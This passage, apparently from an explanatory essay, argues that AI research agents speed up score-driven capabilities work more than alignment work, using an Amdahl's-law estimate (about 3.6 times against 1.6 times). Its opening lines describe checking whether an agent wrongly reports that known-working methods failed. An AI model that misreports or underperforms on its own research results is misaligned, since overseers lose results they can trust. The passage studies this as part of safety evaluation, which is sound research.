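Researchers can check for this by giving agents the same task under a neutral description, or by mixing in methods known to work. If an agent reports that one of those methods failed, it is a poor judge of the other methods too. Researchers would have to repeat the check for every new model, because the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

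### Does automation widen the difference?

Some of this evidence suggests that the two fields are becoming more alike. Both now have to judge agents by proxies. In the shadow evaluations, the agents failed for much the same reasons on the question about controlling personas, which was close to alignment, and on the one about tables, which was ordinary machine learning. If developers learn to train better research judgement, both fields should benefit. Alignment is also getting more human effort, at least at OpenAI, where documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

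For now, though, automation probably widens the difference. Agents do best when they can improve a score, and capabilities research has more work of that kind. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* invokes Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If agents speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

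If agents made scored work ten times faster, and scored work took up 80% of capabilities research but 40% of alignment research, capabilities research would go about 3.6 times as fast and alignment research about 1.6 times. Nobody has measured these fractions, and AI as Normal Technology argues that improving scores alone is unlikely to lead to explosive progress. But it also predicts quick gains wherever success is easy to verify. Even modest gains would give alignment researchers less time to study each new generation of models.

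Improving the wrong score faster is also more dangerous in alignment research than in capabilities research because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, an alignment mistake may go unnoticed until after deployment.

The difference would shrink if alignment researchers could find ways to score answers to more of their questions, since agents made very fast progress on the weak-teacher problem once it had a score. It would also shrink if agents became good at choosing and judging ideas. OpenAI's staff say people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. One OpenAI pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at seeing which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.
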